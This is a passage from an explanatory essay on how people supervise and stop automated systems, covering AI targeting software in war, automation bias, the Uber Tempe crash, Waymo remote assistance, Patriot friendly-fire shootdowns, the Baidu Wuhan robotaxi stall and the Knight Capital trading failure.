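Defenders of these systems argue that they give commanders more information. A satellite company told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to view a single day of its images. Without software, most of those images go unseen, including any that would show that a target is now a school. Defenders also say that software speeds up decisions without lowering their quality, that it can record who approved what and on which evidence, and that a commander still decides and remains responsible.

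Defenders of such software can add that people made terrible mistakes without it. Lawfare, an American legal publication, cited US strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten misidentified civilians in 2021. An officer who had used Lavender told +972 Magazine that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

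Critics reply that approval can become meaningless when operators have many targets to review and little time. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. Automation bias and pressure from superiors make this worse. Superiors notice at once when an officer slows the campaign by rejecting a doubtful target, but they may never learn that an approved target was wrong.

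The disagreement depends largely on whether armed forces use the time they save to check each target more thoroughly or to attack more targets with fewer people. Most of the evidence so far points to the second. RUSI judged that Israel's use of AI in Gaza was more about speed than accuracy. In the United States, a strategy launched in 2022 called for real-time mapping of where civilians were and closer analysis of the risks to them before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025 (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for harm prevention features in AI tools, "so they don't get them".

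There is little evidence on the results of using such software. Shabibi's analysis of Maven's early use in Somalia found no sign that it had reduced civilian harm, which rose. But the United States keeps secret which strikes used the software, so the analysis cannot show that Maven caused the increase.

Armed forces could test whether human approval catches the software's errors by recording how often reviewers reject a proposal. If 10% of proposals are wrong and reviewers catch half of the wrong ones, they should reject at least 5% of all proposals. A rejection rate near zero would mean either that the software was almost perfect or that reviewers were missing its errors. To find out which, supervisors could add known errors to the list, count how many the reviewers caught, and remove the rest before any attack. Neither the Israeli nor the American military appears to have published such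 figures.

### Why rules on autonomous weapons rarely apply

A decision-support system proposes targets but doesn't attack them itself, and a person approves each one, so the system doesn't count as an autonomous weapon even if the approval takes 20 seconds. A bomb dropped on an approved target doesn't count either, because it goes where a person sent it. Neither normally needs the Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons.

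Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon similarly restricted the use of Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and for mass domestic surveillance, according to CSIS. The company refused to drop those restrictions in 2026, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. Meanwhile, news reports described American forces using Claude through Maven in Iran. Using Claude to help propose targets that people then approve would not obviously breach the restriction on fully autonomous weapons.

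The law of armed conflict still applies when software proposes targets. Additional Protocol I requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. An officer who knows that one name in ten is wrong and checks only the suspect's sex would struggle to meet either duty. The protocol also requires legal reviews of new weapons and new "means or methods of warfare". Some lawyers argue that this phrase includes targeting software, but states have not settled the point.

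The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants decision-support systems to assist human judgement without replacing it. In its view, the people who plan and decide on attacks must make the legal assessments themselves, whatever the software recommends. To meet that demand, an army would need more than a reviewer's signature. It would have to show reviewers the evidence behind a score, let them seek other evidence, and limit the number of targets to what they could examine properly.

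UN discussions are at an earlier stage. A 2024 General Assembly resolution asked the Secretary-General to gather views and write a report on military AI, and a second resolution in 2025 called a three-day meeting to discuss it (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism*, 2026). The meeting, held in Geneva in June 2026, was the first of its kind under UN auspices (Klare, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, 2026). The Asser Institute (2026), a Dutch centre for international law that sent two researchers, reported that participants increasingly recognised the need to give decision-support systems separate attention. But the 2025 resolution asked states only to exchange views, so the meeting placed no new duties on the armies that use such systems.

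## How people supervise machines that act on their own

An officer who reviews a proposed target can delay the attack by not signing. But a machine that already has permission to act keeps driving, firing or trading while its supervisor thinks. To prevent harm, the supervisor must notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act in time.

These stages can take very different amounts of time. After Citigroup's algorithm began selling the mistaken basket in 2022, the trader took about 11 minutes to notice that the desk's position was wrong and another three to cancel the orders. A quicker way to cancel would have saved three minutes at most. The time available also differs between fields:

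| Supervisor | What signals the problem | Time available | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew of a ship's gun, with a missile a mile away | Radar display | About 5 seconds | Halt the gun |
| Test driver in a self-driving car (Tempe, 2018) | The view of the road | 2 to 4 seconds | Brake or steer |
| Remote assistant to a driverless car | A request from the car | Seconds, or longer if the car has stopped | Answer or suggest a path |
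| Patriot missile crew (Kuwait, 2003) | A threat symbol on a screen | About a minute | Fire or wait |
| Trader watching an algorithm | Alerts, positions and losses | Seconds to minutes | Cancel orders |

### Automation bias and complacency

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of error caused by automation bias, or relying too much on a machine. People make errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission when they follow its wrong advice, sometimes despite evidence against it.

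Complacency is a failure to monitor a machine closely enough, usually because it seldom goes wrong. It mainly affects whether people notice problems, whereas errors of commission arise when people understand the situation badly or decide too quickly. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reviewed the research in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and found that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, especially when failures are rare.

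Improving a machine can make its supervisor worse at catching its mistakes. A driver whose car makes a serious mistake every ten miles gets constant practice at catching them. If the car improves to one mistake every 10,000 miles, many drivers would have to catch about one a year, without warning, after months in which watching the road had made no difference.

### The test driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's procedures required the test driver to watch the road, keep her hands just above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and a camera that faced the driver:

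| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Test driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman by radar and classes her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Predicts that she will move along the next lane | Still looking down as the car leaves a bend |
| 2.6 | Classes her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent and holds back braking | Still looking down |
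| About 1 | Still holds back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Has not yet taken over |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Steers left |

The software discarded the woman's previous positions each time it reclassified her, so it could not predict her path. It was also not designed to handle pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven this stretch about 50,000 times and test drivers had occasionally encountered such pedestrians there.

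Uber had programmed the one-second delay in braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It relied on the test driver to deal with real emergencies. But the system did not alert her when the delay began, and its alarm sounded a fifth of a second before impact.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The test driver had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, while her phone streamed a video throughout. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment and driver oversight, and for a lack of measures against complacency.

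Uber had removed other safeguards that might have made up for her inattention. About five months before the crash, it had stopped putting a second person in each car. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking because the radars might interfere with each other. Simulations by Volvo suggested that this braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Supervisors had video of the drivers but rarely watched it.

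When Uber resumed testing its self-driving cars in December 2018, it put two people in each car and kept Volvo's automatic braking on. A new camera alerted the driver and a supervisor whenever the driver looked away for several seconds, and nobody could spend more than four hours of a shift in the driver's seat.

### How long drivers take to resume control

The person in a level 3 car doesn't have to watch the road but must take over when the system signals them to. In 2017 the British human factors researchers Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested 26 people in a simulator at about 70 miles an hour. They took between about two and 26 seconds to resume control when the situation wasn't urgent, and generally longer if they had been reading. Earlier experiments, which mostly gave drivers only a few seconds' warning, had found an average of about three seconds.

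A car at 70 miles an hour covers about 800 metres in 26 seconds. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, generally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. Ten seconds would have been enough for most of the drivers in the simulator but not for the slowest, so the car has to be able to stop safely without the driver. The experiments timed how soon people took control, which they can do before they understand the traffic around them.

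### Remote assistance

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over. The company that runs it employs remote assistants, who answer questions the car sends or suggest a path while the car keeps driving itself. Because the car sends a request when it needs help, nobody has to watch a screen for hours waiting for a mistake.

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this works, and his office published their replies together. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its assistants can't steer or brake, and that a truck pulls over safely if nobody answers. In Waymo's letter, the process runs as follows:

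1. The car meets something ambiguous and sends a request, even if it could carry on without help.
2. Software assigns the request to a free assistant with training for that type of request. Some requests are as simple as checking whether the car is clean, while others involve finding a way around an obstacle.
3. The assistant looks at the scene and answers. The whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the car continues to make its own driving decisions in the meantime. It resolves most requests itself before an answer arrives.
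4. The car accepts or rejects the advice, and the assistant becomes available to another car.

Assistants can't prevent a sudden collision this way, and Waymo doesn't expect them to, but they can help afterwards. The NTSB reported that after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, an assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

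#### How many cars each assistant covers

About 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 vehicles per assistant, although not every vehicle is on the road at once. Waymo declined to give Markey an official ratio. The fleet has since grown to 4,488 vehicles.

With 70 assistants on duty and 400,000 trips a week, each assistant covered about 34 trips an hour. If a request takes 20 seconds, one assistant can handle at most 180 an hour, or about five per trip. Seventy assistants could be more than enough if the cars seldom need help, but too few if many cars need it at once. Outsiders can't tell which is the case because all seven companies refused to disclose how often assistants intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Axios' *Senator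 calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Markey asked federal safety officials to investigate.

Markey's office also criticised Waymo for having about half its assistants in the Philippines, where they need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. A signal takes about 250 milliseconds to travel one way between those assistants and a car, compared with 150 for assistants in the United States. An extra tenth of a second matters little when a person takes several seconds to answer. It would matter more for remote driving, which research cited by Markey's office suggests can become dangerous with a delay of 300 milliseconds. Tesla allows its staff to drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but told Markey in February that it had used the tool only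 in training.

#### The school bus in Austin

Waymo recalled its cars' software in December 2025 after Texas officials reported at least 19 cases of the cars illegally passing stopped school buses, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent an assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports these as preliminary findings, and the investigators have not yet determined the probable cause.

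Markey's office asked whether the assistant had an American licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. Neither explanation looks likely, because the assistant was in Michigan and the bus was still showing its signals when the car passed it. The assistant may have simply made a mistake or had a poor view. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the assistant answered, which could have made it look as if passing was allowed.

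The companies told Markey that their cars ignore unsafe advice. A car can do this when its own sensors contradict the advice, for example if a cyclist is in the suggested path. Rejecting unsafe advice is much harder when the car requested help because it couldn't resolve the situation itself. Remote assistants also can't help with a problem the car doesn't report, and a car that fails to recognise a closed lane may never report it.

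### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado jet descending towards its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The Patriot battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic identity request, got no reply and fired in self-defence.

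The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado, according to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The inquiry found that the US Army trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training focused on recognising general threats rather than false alarms. If the crew had waited, the aircraft's changing path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it.

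The crew also had very little information with which to question the computer:

- The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad, because it covered types from around the world and not just those Iraq was likely to have.
- The Tornado's identity transponder had a fault that its crew didn't know about.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identity check that all coalition aircraft used.
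- Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing the pilot. The two mistakes made up 18% of Patriot's engagements during the invasion. CNAS (2017), an American defence think tank, attributed them to a mix of human and machine failures.

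The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. The Army's guidance at the time made automatic engagement the default. But in some of that year's friendly fire incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved the attack on a wrongly identified aircraft, according to Kahn and colleagues. Human approval did not prevent these attacks because that person relied on the same mistaken classification.

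Major General Michael Vane, then the Army's air defence chief, worried about crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. At his request, Army researchers spent much of 2004 studying the shootdowns and recommended changes to command and training. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a desktop trainer, which the Army later gained, that lets less experienced crews practise complex firing decisions. Britain began to require a check of each aircraft's transponder after take-off and to modify the Tornado so that a cockpit warning would appear whenever the transponder failed.

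The US Navy had trained its Aegis crews to be more sceptical of their system, but in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes made an even worse mistake, shooting down an Iranian airliner and killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues report that Aegis had correctly identified the plane as a civilian aircraft that was climbing. The crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a military aircraft that was descending.

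### Why a trader watches minutes and not orders

A trading desk's screens typically show each algorithm's holdings, profit or loss, open orders and rejected orders, and alert the person watching when one of these passes a threshold. Even if that person could look at every order, they would learn very little from any single one about whether the algorithm is working.

Suppose a program makes money on 52% of its trades when it works properly, and a fault lowers this to 48%. Even a healthy program loses on nearly half its trades, so one loss is no evidence of a fault. If it makes 250 trades a minute, the share of profitable trades varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

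√(0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 250) ≈ 3.2 percentage points.

A healthy program would therefore drop to 48% or lower in about one minute out of ten. An alert based on each minute's trades would go off about 50 times in an eight-and-a-half-hour trading day even if nothing were wrong, and staff would soon learn to ignore it. Over ten minutes and 2,500 trades, the standard deviation falls to one percentage point. A drop to 48% would almost never happen by chance, so the alert would deserve attention.

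A faulty program can trade for ten minutes before anyone has good evidence of the fault. People are therefore best suited to catching slow faults that break no limit, while fast faults still need an automatic cap.

### How readily people follow a machine's advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested automation bias on about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They then saw advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, which the researchers described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong. Some rounds had no advice, for comparison.

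Participants who received advice changed their answer 23% of the time. Random advice would contradict about half of all first answers, so participants probably changed nearly half of the answers it contradicted. They were slightly more likely to change an answer when the images were harder or the adviser was supposedly well tested, and slightly less likely if they had done well in practice.

The main finding is that people's chance of switching after AI advice varied with their knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI, which the researchers combined into one score. The estimated chance was 20% for people with the lowest scores, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat higher scores, and fell to 16% for those with the highest. A little knowledge may therefore make people trust AI more than they should, although these differences are modest.

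Changing an answer to follow a well-tested system's advice could be sensible rather than a sign of bias, because participants got an average of only 2.65 out of five right in practice rounds, barely better than guessing. They were also members of the public with nothing at stake. Horowitz and Kahn argue that junior military staff would do such a task much as the public does, but trained crews might behave differently. Romeo and Conti (2025) note in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* that research on automation bias in modern workplaces that use AI remains limited.

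### When adding a person adds safety

A supervisor can correct a machine's errors but can also overrule it when it is right. Suppose the machine is wrong in a share e of cases. The supervisor corrects a share c of those errors and wrongly overrules a share f of the machine's correct choices. The error rate with supervision is

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f.

Supervision reduces errors only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × f, where e is the machine's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the supervisor catches, and f is the share of its correct choices that the supervisor wrongly overrules. If the machine is wrong 1% of the time and the supervisor catches half of its errors, f must be below about one in 200. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, f must be below about one in 2,000. Complacency may also lower c as the machine improves. The school bus in Austin and the airliner in 1988 are examples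 of f, because the machine was initially right and a person introduced the error.

The formula weights all errors equally, though they are rarely equally bad. A Patriot crew may lose the people it protects if it wrongly holds fire, or kill allies if it wrongly fires. A supervisor who can only hold fire, or only make a car stop, may be worthwhile despite frequent false alarms if stopping has little downside and could prevent severe harm.

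A person helps most when they have evidence the machine lacks, enough time to use it and a safe way to act on it. A Patriot crew with a working link to headquarters might have learned that the approaching object was a Tornado. Without these conditions, c can be close to zero, and the supervisor mainly gives the organisation someone to blame. An attentive driver could probably have prevented the death in Tempe, so the driver was not simply a scapegoat. But Uber had made her attention the only safeguard and then rarely checked it.

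Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main danger of military AI comes from people relying on it too much, not from autonomy itself. The Patriot cases support only part of this argument. Crews trusted the system too much, but narrower criteria for identifying missiles or a working transponder might have saved the Tornado even if crews had trusted the system just as much.

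#### Fewer alerts, practice and forced delay

The evidence for better designs comes mostly from other fields. In 2009 Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared warnings about dangerous drug combinations at two American medical centres. Doctors followed 29% of the warnings at the centre where the software sorted them by severity and did not interrupt doctors for minor ones, compared with 10% at the centre where every warning interrupted them. The two centres may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that Citigroup's trader might have taken more notice of a single warning about the whole basket than of a window containing 711 warnings.

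Practice with failures also helps. In 2008 J. Elin Bahner and colleagues had 24 people run a simulated industrial plant with software that diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen the software fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though not completely. After the Tempe crash, Uber added training in emergency manoeuvres and the system's limitations, but it introduced so many other measures at the same time that nobody can isolate the training's effect.

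Forcing people to think before they accept advice can also reduce over-reliance. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 199 people who used AI advice to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to give their own answer first, wait for the advice or ask to see it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who immediately received the advice with an explanation. However, participants rated the most effective designs lowest.

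A delay is practical when a trader is about to release a basket of orders or an officer is reviewing a building that isn't going to move, but it is riskier when a threat is approaching. A rule that made the Patriot crew wait would probably have saved the Tornado, but against a real anti-radiation missile the same delay could have led to the crew's deaths.

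## How a machine is stopped, and what stopping costs

A machine can be stopped safely only if it can reach a state in which it can do nothing for a while without causing harm. Reaching such a state is easy for a trading program, harder for a car in traffic and sometimes impossible for a missile in flight. Designers therefore have to decide what triggers a stop, who may order it and what the machine leaves behind.

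### How a driverless car brings itself to a stop

A driverless car that cannot continue safely has to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stop. It typically does so in four steps:

1. A trigger starts the process. The car may detect a failed sensor, lose data it needs or come to the edge of its operational design domain. In California a remote operator must also be able to immobilise the car, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).
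2. The software chooses a place from those it can still reach with the equipment that still works.
3. The car slows down and stops, usually with its hazard lights on.
4. It alerts the company, whose staff talk to any passengers and send a crew if the car can't move again.

The fault limits where a vehicle can stop. *Minimal risk condition*, a definition from Britain's standards body, BSI, gives two examples. A car on a fast road with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder and slow gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged front lidar might halt immediately. The UN rules on automated driving systems require the stop but do not specify how to make it. Governments adopted these rules in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*,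 accepts a stop in the lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in a parking space.

Braking harder stops a car in a shorter distance but gives the driver behind much less time to react. A car travelling at speed v and slowing at a constant rate a needs a distance of v² ÷ 2a to stop. At 30 metres a second (about 67 miles an hour), gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared takes 225 metres and 15 seconds. Hard braking at 8 metres per second squared takes 56 metres and less than four seconds.

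Moving a car to a safer place can do more harm than leaving it where it stopped. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her 20 feet, injuring her further, because its software had not recognised that she was underneath.

Regulators may not hear about a badly placed stop. In a comment on the UN text, SAE's *ADS* (2026) noted that companies need not report a car that reaches its minimal risk condition in an "unsafe location", a term the text does not define. California now requires reports of "immobilizations", but only when a car stops in an active lane and a person has to retrieve it or drive it away, so a car that blocks a junction for ten minutes and then drives on does not count as one.

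### When stopped cars block the road

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they went through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes, though, a car sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer.

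By about 5 p.m. cars were sending far more of these requests than usual, and some stood at dark junctions while they waited. As a rough estimate, if 400 cars sent requests at once and all of the roughly 70 assistants on duty took 20 seconds per answer, the last car would wait about two minutes. If the confusion at the junctions lengthened each answer to a minute, the last car would wait about six minutes.

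Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. In a filing to California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo added that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

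San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) gave a harsher account after a public hearing in March. It said at least three cars had hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. It also said over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that is probably the number of stops, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area. The two accounts agree better on retrievals. The authority counted at least 63, just under 4% of the 1,593 stops. At most, those 63 or so stops would count as immobilizations under California's new definition.

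Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who studies driverless-car safety, called the episode an "operational management failure". The timing supports him, because Waymo had detected dark signals from noon but did not suspend service until almost an hour after the requests surged. It has since added an automatic alert for such surges and a way to tell cars that a whole district has lost power, so that they request help less often. That should keep roads clearer, but it removes a human check at some junctions where the car's software is uncertain.

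Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, observed that in a jam of stalled driverless cars, some were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. That is hard for an assistant who deals with one car's request at a time.

#### The mass stall in Wuhan

A more complete failure followed in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. Police began to receive reports at 8:57 p.m. that Baidu's driverless taxis were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic police officer who put the number of taxis at 100 or more. Some had stopped on ring roads and elevated roads. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and GDN Online cited local reports that people were inside for nearly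 two hours. Police reported no injuries. Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports that videos showed other vehicles had rear-ended some of the taxis.

Calling for help is the last step of the stop, and it failed for some passengers. One said that calls from the emergency button kept getting cut off and that Baidu's customer line answered only after more than 20 calls, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Another reached an agent within seconds and walked away.

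Police blamed a "system failure" in their first statement. A Chinese technology column, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributed the stall to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud servers, which made each car carry out its minimal risk stop on the spot. Baidu had not published a cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). If the column is right, the cars did what their designers intended, but a response that is reasonable for one car is a poor one when 100 cars on main roads lose their connection together.

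China stopped issuing new permits for level 4 cars (Bloomberg, *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage*, 2026) but was granting them again by July (San Vicente, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents*, 2026). Baidu's service returned to some outer districts of Wuhan in August. A draft national standard, completed in June, would require a car to handle a weak connection or missing remote help with its own systems. Dependence on a connection could also matter in an earthquake or a wildfire, when mobile networks fail just as fire engines need the roads.

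### Calling off a weapon

An operator can abort an attack only while the link to the weapon works. When the operator sends the command, the weapon pulls out of its dive to circle, land or destroy itself. The American Switchblade, a small loitering munition, has a "wave-off" command for this purpose.

An abort command must come early enough for the munition to pull up. Suppose a munition dives at 50 metres a second. The operator needs three seconds to notice a child and react, the signal takes half a second, and the munition takes two seconds to pull up. In those 5.5 seconds it flies 275 metres, so the abort comes too late if the child appears when the munition is closer than that to its target.

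Designers can add a time-out that works without a communications link. When a timer expires or fuel runs low, the weapon disarms its fuse or blows itself up away from people. Harpy, the radar-seeking munition, destroys itself if it finds no target. A Hague convention of 1907 applied the same idea when it prohibited torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing, and free-floating contact mines that stay dangerous for more than an hour after their users lose control of them.

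Modern mine law also specifies how reliable a time-out must be. Under a 1996 protocol, at least 90% of remotely delivered anti-personnel mines must self-destruct within 30 days, and a back-up must deactivate enough of the rest that no more than one in 1,000 of the total still works after 120 days. An army that scatters 10,000 mines could lawfully leave 1,000 live after a month and ten after four months. No comparable figure exists for loitering munitions, although a munition that fails to self-destruct leaves an armed warhead wherever it lands.

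The hardest choice is whether a weapon should continue an attack after losing contact with its operator. Aborting would let an enemy with a jammer stop every attack. But if the weapon continues, as Ukrainian drones do once they have locked onto a target, nobody can stop it, even if the target has surrendered or a bus has pulled up alongside.

Stopping a defensive weapon is dangerous when an attack is coming, and the crew may not know one is coming until a few seconds before impact. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. The ship's Phalanx gun was in standby and did not fire, and 37 sailors died. Captains had reasons to keep such a gun out of automatic mode, since the Gulf was full of aircraft that were not attacking anyone.

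### Kill switches and the Knight Capital failure

Stopping a trading algorithm looks easy by comparison. A kill switch first blocks new orders from leaving the firm. It then sends each exchange a request to cancel the orders still open and checks the confirmations, because some orders will have traded in the meantime. Many exchanges also cancel a firm's orders automatically if its connection drops, and EU exchanges must be able to cancel them at the firm's request when its own systems can't.

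Stopping a trading program doesn't undo its completed trades. If the program has bought $10 million of shares and was about to sell matching futures to protect against a fall in price, stopping it halfway leaves the firm with unprotected shares. Somebody then has to decide whether to hold or sell them.

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure to a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on the servers that sent orders to exchanges. The function had a counter that stopped it once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

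In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused a marker that had once activated Power Peg, which Knight meant to delete. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight required no second person to check. On 1 August the failure unfolded as follows:

- From about 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
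- At 9:30 the market opened. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth activated Power Peg, which had lost its counter and kept sending orders for purchases and sales it had already completed.
- Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for unmatched trades, but could not quickly tell where it came from.
- While the system was still trading, technicians removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. Those servers then activated Power Peg too, and the flood of orders grew.

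In about 45 minutes Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, covering over 397 million shares in 154 companies. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it had sold $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own. The loss exceeded $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Knight already had a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The two unwanted positions totaled $6.65 billion, so they grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. At that rate, an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted in about a second. Knight's monitoring screen gave no automatic warnings, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

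The loss left Knight short of capital, and in July 2013 its parent company merged with a rival, GETCO. That October, Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the first case the SEC brought under its market access rule (SEC, 2013).

#### A trigger, an owner and a rehearsed procedure

Knight's staff could have disconnected the servers, but that ability was of little use without a trigger, such as a position size at which trading had to stop. The SEC found that technical staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without it, they tried to find the fault first, and a repair that looked sensible multiplied it. A rehearsed procedure would have had them disconnect the servers before looking for the fault.

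Clear responsibility for stopping matters because a halt is embarrassing if the alarm is false. Suppose a needless halt costs a firm $1 million in lost business, and a real fault costs $10 million for each minute of delay. Once the chance of a real fault exceeds 10%, waiting another minute for certainty loses more on average than stopping immediately. A technician who will be blamed for the lost $1 million may want to be much surer than that before stopping. A firm can remove this hesitation by naming a person who may halt trading on suspicion alone, and by promising not to punish reasonable false alarms.

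Waymo had much the same gap during the power cut. It could suspend its service and call cars back, but it had no automatic alert for a surge in requests until afterwards.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops a market instead of a single firm. In the United States the market-wide rule depends on how far the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen since the previous day's close:

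| Fall in the index | Level, if it closed at 6,000 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | 15-minute halt, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13% | 5,220 | Another 15-minute halt, with the same exception |
| 20% | 4,800 | Trading ends for the day |

The halt gives people time to find out what has happened, raise money and check their algorithms. Trading stopped at the 7% level four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

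A second rule, "limit up-limit down", covers individual shares. American exchanges adopted it after the flash crash of 2010. It sets a band around a reference price, which is roughly the average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 5% either way for large companies' shares above $3 and 10% for most others above $3, with wider bands for cheaper shares. For a large company with a reference price of $50, it runs from

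$50 × 0.95 = $47.50 to $50 × 1.05 = $52.50.

Nobody may trade a share outside its price band, which might run from $47.50 to $52.50. If the lowest offer to sell falls to $47.50 and stays there for 15 seconds, the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes. For large companies, the band doubles in width in the last 25 minutes of the day, to between $45 and $55 in this example.

#### Nearly 1,300 halts in one day

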